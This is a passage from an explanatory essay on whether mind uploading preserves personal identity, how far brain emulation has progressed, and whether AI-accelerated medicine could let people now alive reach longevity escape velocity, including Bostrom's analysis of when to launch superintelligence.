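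Olson objects that this brings in the body only when it is convenient. If Anna can survive without her body, why should having it decide which of two candidates she is? Nozick can fairly answer that closeness can depend on both mind and body. A candidate without Anna's body could then be close enough to be her, yet lose to one who has it, just as a runner-up can be good enough for a job that goes to someone better. It is harder to accept that a person's survival could depend on events elsewhere that have no effect on them.

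Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people are wrong to care about identity in itself when they think about survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of Anna's brain into a different body, and that either half could support her whole mind. If only one transplant succeeds, most people would say that she survives as that patient. If both succeed, she can't be identical to both patients, but the second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit inferred that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which Anna has with both patients.

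| View | One upload, brain destroyed | One upload, brain unharmed | Two uploads, brain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | Anna is the upload | Anna no longer exists | Anna no longer exists |
| Closest continuer | Anna is the upload | Anna is the woman with the brain | Anna no longer exists |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues in both | What matters continues in both |
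| People are organisms | Anna is dead | Anna is the woman with the brain | Anna is dead |

Parfit's view deals best with the double upload, but the unharmed Anna would find it hard to accept. On this view, if the clinic tells her that the copy is running well and that she will die on Friday, she should think this nearly as good as living on. Parfit accepted that conclusion about a similar case. Anna would be afraid, and Moravec calls this kind of fear an evolutionary hangover from a time when each person had only one copy. He may be right about where the fear came from, but that doesn't show that it is mistaken.

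### A hundred steps of one per cent

Chalmers gives an argument against uploading and an argument for it. The argument against it starts from the case in which the brain survives. He imagines that a computer copies a man called Dave, which leaves BioDave, with the original brain, and DigiDave, the upload:

1. If Dave's brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the brain is destroyed either.
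3. Therefore DigiDave is not Dave when the brain is destroyed.

A follower of Nozick rejects premise 2. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to follow Parfit and say that Dave survives as both, in the sense of survival that matters, though he admits that this raises awkward questions about which of them owns Dave's house.

The argument for uploading replaces Dave's brain slowly. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of it with silicon circuits that do exactly the same work, so the job takes 100 months. Let Dave₀ be the man at the start and Daveₙ the man after *n* months:

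1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

Premise 2 relies on the rule that if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*, which also caused the trouble with copies. Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to say that replacing some particular 1% kills him. If 1% seems a lot, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time, and the objector then has to say that the death of a single neuron can kill a person.

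One objection is that survival comes in degrees. If each statement in premise 1 is only 99% true and the shortfalls add up, a conclusion that depends on a hundred of them can be entirely untrue. Arguments of this form fail in other cases. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, but removing enough grains does. Chalmers replies that there is no clear reason to think Dave is slowly dying, and that if he is, the normal replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone.

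Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives a replacement spread over 100 months, he should also survive one that takes a few hours, then minutes, then seconds, and so perhaps an instant replacement of the whole brain. This is another argument by small steps, but it is easier to resist, because an instant replacement skips the stage in which new parts work alongside the old ones and take over from them. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading on related grounds. It appeals to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones.

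Even slow replacement can produce two candidates for the original person. Thomas Hobbes made this point in the seventeenth century about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. If someone kept the old planks and reassembled them, two ships would have a claim to be the original. Surgeons could likewise keep the tissue alive after removing it from Dave, reassemble it and wake it up. A defender of gradual uploading therefore needs an answer like Nozick's or Parfit's.

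Chalmers leans towards optimism about instant uploading, but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual kind.

### Whether anyone is there, and whether it is the same person

An upload could be conscious without being Anna. Chalmers compares such an upload to a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone shot Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. A conscious upload that wasn't Anna would be a new person who deserved decent treatment and believed she was Anna.

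Someone who agrees with Searle that running a program is not enough for understanding will think that the upload has no mind, so the question of identity hardly arises. Chalmers argues against this by asking what would happen to Dave's consciousness during a gradual replacement:

- It might vanish when surgeons replace one particular neuron, which is very hard to believe.
- It might fade. Halfway through, Dave might see only shades of grey, yet he would name every colour correctly and insist that nothing had changed.
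- It might stay as it was. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But those patients walk into furniture and have brain damage that explains the false belief, while Dave would behave normally in every way. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system, reject the argument. They hold that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it reproduced everything a brain does. Chalmers's argument makes that position look strange without refuting it. The argument also depends on a computer being able to reproduce what neurons do, which Penrose denies.

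Asking an upload would not establish whether the original person had survived. In a panel discussion printed in Partisan Review, Kurzweil imagined his own upload recalling his childhood in Queens and announcing that the technology really works. A copy with his memories would say this whether it was Kurzweil, somebody new or something that felt nothing at all. Chalmers expects friends and relatives of the first partial uploads to be convinced anyway. He may be right, but their belief would not show that the person had survived.

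### Schneider's and Olson's objections

The philosopher Susan Schneider criticises patternism in *Artificial You* (2019). She rejects the common claim that the mind is the brain's software, because a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, which exists at no particular place and can't have a headache. Minds have causes and effects, and they exist at particular times. A patternist can say that the mind is the running of the program, which does happen somewhere. But then each machine's run of the program is a separate event, and the patternist still has to explain why one of them is Anna.

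Schneider also argues that people, like other concrete objects, follow continuous paths through space and time. When a scanner sends data from Anna's skull to a computer across the room, nothing that could be Anna travels between them. This is a reason to doubt that a person could survive by being scanned and copied. The argument seems weaker against replacing neurons with circuits inside the skull, because that involves no jump in location, but Schneider and Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about gradual uploading too.

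Olson is an animalist, someone who thinks people are animals, members of the species *Homo sapiens*. His main argument is that an animal is sitting in your chair, and since it has a working brain, it thinks. If you were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you couldn't know which one you were. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. An animal can't move into a computer, because sending a description of an organism doesn't send the organism. An animalist would say that Moravec's patient dies on the operating table, when the body does.

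Transplants are a problem for animalism. If surgeons moved Anna's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there. Olson has to say that she stays behind without it. The example gives only limited support to the idea that a person could survive uploading, because the surgeons move a living organ. Someone could hold that people go wherever their working brains go and still think that uploading is fatal.

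Olson imagines two societies that have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to answer questions about his work, because it would be cruel to interrogate the man himself. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract visitors. Both would have to run the same scan on the same kind of computer. Olson thinks it is absurd that the same procedure could serve both aims, since an original is always different from a replica, as the real Rosetta Stone is from a perfect imitation. A patternist can answer that nobody asks which copy of a novel is the real novel. Much of the dispute is about whether a person is more like the stone or the novel. People care about a particular husband or daughter, and not about anyone exactly similar, which suggests that a person is more like the stone.

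### What philosophers and other people think

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One item was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 27% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54% towards death, while the rest gave other answers.

The same survey included a question about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 35% of respondents called this survival and 40% called it death. Both procedures copy a person and destroy the original, so the lower survival figure for uploading probably comes partly from doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. The uploading question didn't specify how quickly the upload happens, so a philosopher who accepts only gradual uploading had no simple way to say so.

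Whether philosophers think a person would survive teletransportation depends heavily on what they think a person is. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who held a psychological view of identity thought that people would survive it, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. These results show that patternism is a disputed premise among people who have studied it, though they don't settle whether it is true.

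Psychologists have mostly asked people whether uploading is morally acceptable. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which 952 participants read a story modelled on Moravec's surgery. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants approved more if they knew more science fiction or were anxious about death, and less if they valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo says that his group has repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and can't explain it.

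In one of the four studies, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read that the scientist had moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The destination made no significant difference. With about forty people per version, though, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports a similar study of 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.6 among people who believed death is the end, 4.2 among the unsure and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved slightly less, but this accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

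None of these studies measures belief in patternism. In the story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, which gives readers the answer to the question philosophers argue about. The researchers also had the body die so that readers wouldn't think about two copies of the same mind, a possibility that makes many people doubt that uploading is survival.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) distinguishes a simulation of a brain from an emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. Asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that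 there wasn't one.

In 1986 Moravec suggested a wearable computer that would study its owner for years, learn to fool the owner's friends on the phone, and take over the owner's life at death. By this distinction, the computer would be a simulation. Even a patternist has little reason to think the owner would survive as this machine, because it reproduces the owner's behaviour but not the process in the owner's head. Better language models make this kind of imitation more achievable, but they don't bring emulation closer.

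An emulation requires scientists to record a brain's activity, map its structure and run a model based on both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe large advances since 2008 in all of these, mostly in small animals:

| Task | What researchers can do | What they cannot do yet |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Follow nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish, or about a million in a mouse, through slow chemical signals | Record every spike of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once |
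| Mapping | Trace the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly | Trace the complete wiring of a mammal's brain |
| Modelling | Reproduce some known circuit activity of a fly, and run simplified networks approaching human size | Work out from the wiring alone how the neurons behave |

A shortage of data is now a bigger obstacle than computing power, although memory and the connections between chips still limit large models. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. It may have to include hormones, individual proteins and the cells that surround neurons. Patternism doesn't specify how much detail is enough. If an emulation left out some brain chemistry and Anna came out calmer and less funny, a patternist would have to decide whether enough of her pattern had survived.

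Cost gives a rough idea of how far off a map of a human brain is. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first complete map, of a tiny worm in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The cost has therefore halved about every five years. At $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Lowering that to $1 billion would take about 13 more halvings, which would last until the 2090s at the same rate, or until the early 2050s if the cost halved every two years. Both dates are for mapping the wiring alone, and they are probably too early even at those rates, because human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

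Mapping a brain at this level of detail destroys it, because technicians have to preserve it chemically and cut it into extremely thin slices. The philosophical case for survival is stronger with gradual replacement, but that needs machines that can measure and replace living neurons one by one, and nobody knows how to build them. The first human uploads, if there are any, will therefore probably come from scanning and copying.

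### From a date for AI to a date for uploading

Moravec predicted when the computer in his imagined operating room would exist, but gave no year for the surgery that would transfer a person's mind to it. The forecasts of HLMI and AGI don't give a year for such a transfer either, because they don't cover brain scanning.

An optimist can reply that intelligent machines would do the neuroscience. AI already traces neurons in microscope images, which is one reason mapping has become cheaper, but people still have to correct its mistakes by hand. Better AI should reduce that work. It would help less with slow laboratory work, such as growing animals, slicing tissue and checking whether an emulated mouse behaves like the original.

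Suppose that when human-level AI arrives, emulating a person still requires fifty years of work at the old pace, half of it analysis and half laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis 25 times as fast and the laboratory work twice as fast, the job takes

25/25 + 25/2 = 13.5 years

Even if the analysis took no time, the laboratory work would take twelve and a half years. These numbers are invented, and robots might speed up the laboratory work much more. But anyone who uses a date for AI as a date for uploading is assuming that the delay between them is close to zero.

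People who expect to die before uploading is possible might preserve their brains. Chalmers discusses cryonics, in which a company freezes a person's brain or body shortly after death in the hope that someone will later revive or upload it. Nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information. He also considers having a superintelligence rebuild people from recordings, writings and other people's memories, which would require even more guesswork.

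Doubt about whether a person would survive a destructive scan should matter more to some people than to others. A healthy forty-year-old who thinks the chance of surviving is one in three would be risking decades of life, while someone with a day to live would be risking only that day. People who sign up for cryonics must also decide in advance whether future doctors may scan the brain and discard it, or must wait until they can revive it. If Olson is right, only revival could bring the person back.

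## The argument that people now alive may escape death

Technological optimists think many people now alive could stay alive in healthy bodies if advanced AI arrives soon and speeds up medicine enough to make ageing treatable. Those people wouldn't need to know whether an upload of them would be the same person.

The argument requires every step to succeed. Suppose a 60-year-old thinks there is a 60% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040, a 40% chance that, if it does, doctors can treat ageing by 2050, and a 40% chance of living until 2050 without such treatment. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or just under 10%.

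### What escape velocity requires

If medical progress adds *a* years of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, someone who starts with *L* years left has about *L* − *n*(1 − *a*) after *n* years. For a person who starts with 30:

| Added by progress each year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 years left | 20 years left |
| 0.2 years | 26 years left | 22 years left |
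| 1.2 years | 31 years left | 32 years left |

In the middle row, progress only slows the decline in the person's remaining life expectancy. In the bottom row, remaining life expectancy is higher at the end of the decade than at the start, which is called longevity escape velocity.

The calculation is slightly too simple, because people who survive a year lose less than a full year of life expectancy. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, gives a newborn boy a life expectancy of 75.8 years. But a man of 78 can expect about nine more years, because the average for his age leaves out everyone who died younger.

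Death rates show more clearly how much faster medicine would have to improve. An adult's risk of dying within a year roughly doubles every eight years, which is an increase of about 9% a year. To keep that risk from rising as people age, medicine would have to lower the death rate at every age by about 8% a year. The central projection in the Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) is that death rates will fall by 0.73% a year over most of the next 75 years. Each year's fall would reduce an adult's risk about as much as being one month younger. In the projection with the fastest fall, 1.24% a year, the reduction is equivalent to being less than two months younger.

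Kurzweil's estimate that research already adds four months to life expectancy each year therefore looks high. In *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise*, Gander accepts Kurzweil's date of 2032 but puts the present gain at only several weeks a year. To add a full year each year, progress would have to be three times as fast on Kurzweil's figure and about eleven times as fast on the official projection. The argument depends on AI to produce that increase, because the existing trend does not.

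### Kurzweil's bridges and Amodei's compressed century

In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman described three bridges to a much longer life. The first is what people can already do, such as dieting, exercising, taking supplements and catching diseases early. The second is biotechnology that can reprogram the body, and the third is microscopic robots that repair cells from inside. Each bridge is supposed to keep people alive until the next is available. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects the robots in the 2030s and adds a fourth bridge for the 2040s, backing up the mind on a computer.

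Because of the bridges, Kurzweil's argument requires only enough progress by 2029 to keep people alive until the next advances, not a cure for ageing. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he limits his forecast of escape velocity by 2035 to people who are diligent about their health. This condition makes the forecast harder to test, because anyone's failure to benefit could be put down to a lack of diligence. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

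One of Kurzweil's earlier forecasts about his own body has failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, he claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

The chapter has the same title as a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, and so fit fifty to a hundred years of progress into five to ten. He thought a few discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes, account for much of biology's progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers would make them sooner. But he did not think intelligence alone would be enough, since experiments take time and some data don't exist yet.

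He listed a human lifespan of 150 years among the possible results. He called this "on trend" because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. After that, people might reach escape velocity, though he said there was no guarantee that it was biologically possible.

The comparison with the twentieth century is weak. Most of that century's increase in life expectancy came from saving babies, children and young adults from infections. In the United States, life expectancy at 65 rose only from about 12 more years to about 18. Doubling life expectancy again would mean keeping old people alive far longer, which medicine has never done on that scale.

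Amodei has kept this hope but has written more about the dangers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he suggested that AI might double lifespans within five to ten years. A year later he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom describes it as an almost overwhelming list of ways AI could go wrong, but still reads it as a call to press on. But by September 2026, Amodei was asking companies to slow down. Slowing down would also delay medical advances, so he apparently thinks the extra safety is worth the wait.

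### Who would still be alive

Three forecasts from earlier sections give dates for human-level AI of 2029 (Kurzweil), 2042 (AI Impacts' researchers) and 2050 (LEAP's experts, assuming it happens this century). The Social Security Administration's death rates give American men roughly these chances of living from the end of 2026 to the end of each year:

| Age now | Alive in 2029 | Alive in 2042 | Alive in 2050 |
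|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| 60 | 96% | 70% | 43% |
| 78 | 85% | 14% | Under 1% |

The choice of forecast has little effect on the 40-year-old's chance of living to the predicted date, but a very large effect on that of the 78-year-old, who is Kurzweil's age. Women have better chances than men, but a woman of 78 still has only about a one in five chance of living to 2042.

These are averages over everyone, so a healthy non-smoker has better odds. They also assume that death rates stay as they were in 2023. A table for people now alive would need death rates that nobody has observed yet. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) notes that even for past generations, such tables usually can't be based entirely on observed data. But if death rates fall as the Social Security Administration projects, the 60-year-old's chance of reaching 2050 rises by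 only a few percentage points.

A delay between AI and treatment matters much more. If a treatment for ageing arrives ten years after human-level AI, the 60-year-old's chances of living to see it drop from 96% to about 77%, from 70% to about 35%, and from 43% to about 9%. The treatment must also work on the people who reach it. One that keeps a healthy 50-year-old from ageing may do little for a man of 94 with a failing heart.

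Someone unsure which forecast is right can combine them. Suppose they think the treatment is equally likely to arrive in 2029, in 2042, in 2050, or too late for anyone now over 40. Their chance of living to see it is about 69% at age 40, 52% at 60 and 25% at 78. About 85% of the 78-year-old man's chance comes from the 2029 date. He has reason to hope the 2029 forecast is right, but this doesn't make it more likely.

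### Limits in the death records

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries whose people live longest. Life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly than before in most of these places. Olshansky had expected this since 1990. He told TIME (2024) that the rise would slow as "the ability to manufacture time begins to wane".

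His reasoning is partly arithmetic. Saving a baby adds some eighty years of life, while saving a woman of 88 adds only a few, because she will soon die of something else. Once most people live to be old, even large medical advances add little to the average lifespan. If the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, halving it at every age adds only about eight years. Raising life expectancy from 84 to 110 would require cutting death rates at every age by about nine tenths.

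The study also found that ages at death have moved closer together. The longevity physician Peter Attia takes this as evidence that people are crowding towards a limit that has not moved. Discussing the study in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair also notes that average life expectancy rose while maximum lifespan did not. Olshansky and colleagues conclude that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports that they make an exception for treatments that substantially slow the biology of ageing.

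The optimists are counting on that exception. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* replies that the old trend comes from treating diseases one at a time, and that a field trying to treat the causes of ageing should do better. It admits that hardly any of this work has reached patients. Within limits, the reply is fair, since death records from 1990 to 2019 can't show how well a treatment that didn't exist would have worked.

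People who announced limits to life expectancy have also been wrong. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, a 2002 paper by James Oeppen and James Vaupel, collects examples. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated a ceiling of 64.75 years, when the life expectancy of women in New Zealand was already higher. Olshansky's forecast has held up better. In 1990 he and his colleagues thought average life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85 unless someone slowed ageing, and for men and women together it has barely passed 85 anywhere.

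His study is therefore strong evidence against the view that ordinary medical progress will reach escape velocity, but weaker evidence against the view that AI will find a new kind of treatment. Anyone who holds the second view still needs positive evidence, and most of it comes from animals. In a 2009 experiment, mice began taking the drug rapamycin at about 20 months old, roughly equivalent to 60 in a human. The age by which 90% of them had died rose by 14% for females and 9% for males. An equal effect in people would be worth having but would fall far short of escape velocity, and no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in humans.

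### The time that trials and ageing take

Even a superb researcher has to wait for the results of a clinical trial. Suppose a drug lowers the yearly death rate of 70-year-olds from 2.5% to 2%. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 25 people would die in a year without the drug and 20 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To get a clearer result, researchers can recruit more people or wait longer. American researchers planned to follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years in a trial of the diabetes drug metformin against ageing.

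A trial with 10,000 people in each group might be enough to show within a year that the drug prevents deaths, but a one-year trial of any size could not show what the drug does after twenty years. This is a serious problem for drugs against ageing, because healthy people would take them for decades and a rare late side effect could cancel the benefit.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the effect. Very effective treatments can go faster. The first Covid vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year. He also hopes for reliable biomarkers of ageing, such as chemical changes in the blood that would show within months whether a treatment works. Kurzweil expects computers to simulate much of the testing.

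Biomarkers would help a great deal, but researchers first have to establish that people whose markers improve live longer, which takes years. Simulations have the same problem, since researchers must check them against real bodies. The Covid vaccines were also easier to test than treatments for ageing would be, because people catch the virus within weeks, whereas ageing takes decades to kill them.

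The biologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularized the idea of escape velocity, has a better answer. He regards ageing as accumulated damage, and thinks doctors could repair it without fully understanding it. Suppose a treatment in 2040 makes a 60-year-old as healthy as a 40-year-old. She won't be in the same condition again until about 2060, which gives researchers twenty years to learn to repair the damage the first treatment missed. On this view, nobody has to test a treatment for a thousand years before using it. But the first treatment would still have to give her those twenty years and go through ordinary trials.

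### The same premises as an argument against delay

If AI could save people from dying of old age, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, works out what this argument implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and says that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

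His calculations take a person-affecting perspective, which means they count only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. (At that constant risk, about half of people would live another thousand years.) If the alternative is never to build it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

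(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would drop to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at the start and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the risk after it (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

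*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out below zero. Some of his results are:

| Risk of catastrophe at the start | No safety progress | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
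| 95% | Launch now | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |

The 20% row shows the trade-off. If the risk falls by 10% a year, delaying the launch by a year makes it about two percentage points safer. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have saved them. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is short.

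By this calculation, people should launch immediately even at a 95% risk if safety isn't improving, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 they would otherwise expect. Bostrom knows that few people value years this way, so he also tries models in which later years count for less. Discounting future years by 3% annually changes the answer for a 50% risk without safety progress from "now" to "never". In most of his other cases, the best delay is still at most a few years. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, because researchers can study the actual system during the pause.

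These short delays depend on the premise that ageing is curable. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of almost eleven years, instead of eight months, if superintelligence would extend life expectancy only to 60 years. Someone who finds Olshansky more convincing than Kurzweil should therefore favour a much longer wait.

Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick may die before a later one.

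Counting future people changes the answer. Suppose a fifty-year delay deprived all eight billion people now alive of their chance of a very long life, but lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. If a trillion people would live in the future provided humanity survived, the delay would save a hundred billion of them on average. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this impersonal perspective, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it might be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

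*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban that might last decades and treats even a 10% chance of extinction as a reason for governments to act. It notes that a ban would forgo some benefits of AI. Under Bostrom's simple formula, a 10% risk justifies no delay unless safety work cuts the risk by about a fifth every year. The two sides could therefore disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every probability.

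Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures only how long and how well people live, although most people also care about what happens after they die. He thinks few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. The objection about consent seems right about the surgery comparison, because a patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation.

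In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Another participant defended its relevance, pointing out that people spend far more on their living families than on distant descendants. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care a good deal about whether there are any.

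### Whether an endless life would be good

All of this assumes that more life is worth having. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that endless life would not be. The essay is named after Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

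Williams thought this would happen to anyone. What keeps people going, in his view, are categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child, which give them a reason to stay alive. A desire to eat if one is going to be alive anyway doesn't. He then posed a dilemma:

1. If a person's character stays the same for ever, everything that could interest someone of that character will eventually have happened, and the person will be bored.
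2. If the character changes enough to prevent this, the later person's life may have so little to do with the earlier person's aims that the earlier one has no reason to want it.

Williams thought that a person can live too long, but he still thought that death is usually bad, because most people die while they have things they want to do.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He agreed that some pleasures use themselves up. For example, someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may not want to do it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, can be repeated indefinitely with enough time in between. As for the second half of the dilemma, people's characters already change a great deal between 15 and 70, and few 15-year-olds would rather die than become a 70-year-old with different interests.

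Fischer seems to have the better argument, at least for people who enjoy many things. His confidence about repeatable pleasures and Williams's prediction of boredom are both guesses, because nobody knows what ten thousand years of Mozart would be like. Escape velocity also wouldn't force anyone to live for ever, since people would still die in accidents and someone as tired of life as Elina could stop taking the treatment. Williams's argument supports keeping that option open but gives people little reason to die at 80.

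A more modest objection is that a life is complete at about seventy, so extending it further is pointless. Bostrom notes that accepting this would make much longer delays to AI reasonable. He rejects it because he thinks people are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

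### Whether the hope is religious

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others had adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where they will live in glorified bodies. In the technological version, people suffer from the limits of the human body, the singularity brings the new world, and they enter it as machines or with bodies that don't decay. Geraci mainly explained where these ideas come from and how they benefit the people who hold them, for example by raising the prestige of robotics.

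Kurzweil had already denied in 2005 that he was looking for a substitute for religion. He said he began studying trends in technology to time his own inventions. Even if he is wrong about his motives, they don't show that his claims are false. Many early chemists hoped to make gold or an elixir of life, and some of what they discovered was true anyway.

A motive can still make someone's testimony less useful. If Kurzweil would predict escape velocity within his lifetime whether or not it was coming, his prediction would give other people no reason to change their minds. The suspicion that he would do so resembles the Maes-Garreau law, which did poorly as a general rule about forecasters but may fit him.

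Kurzweil's predictions also differ from the belief in resurrection at the end of time because they have dates by which they can be proved wrong. If diligent people are still losing most of a year of life expectancy with every birthday in 2036, he will have been wrong. He could then choose a later date, as some religious groups have done when the world failed to end. How he and his readers respond would be better evidence of whether their belief works like a faith than any likeness between the singularity and the Book of Revelation.
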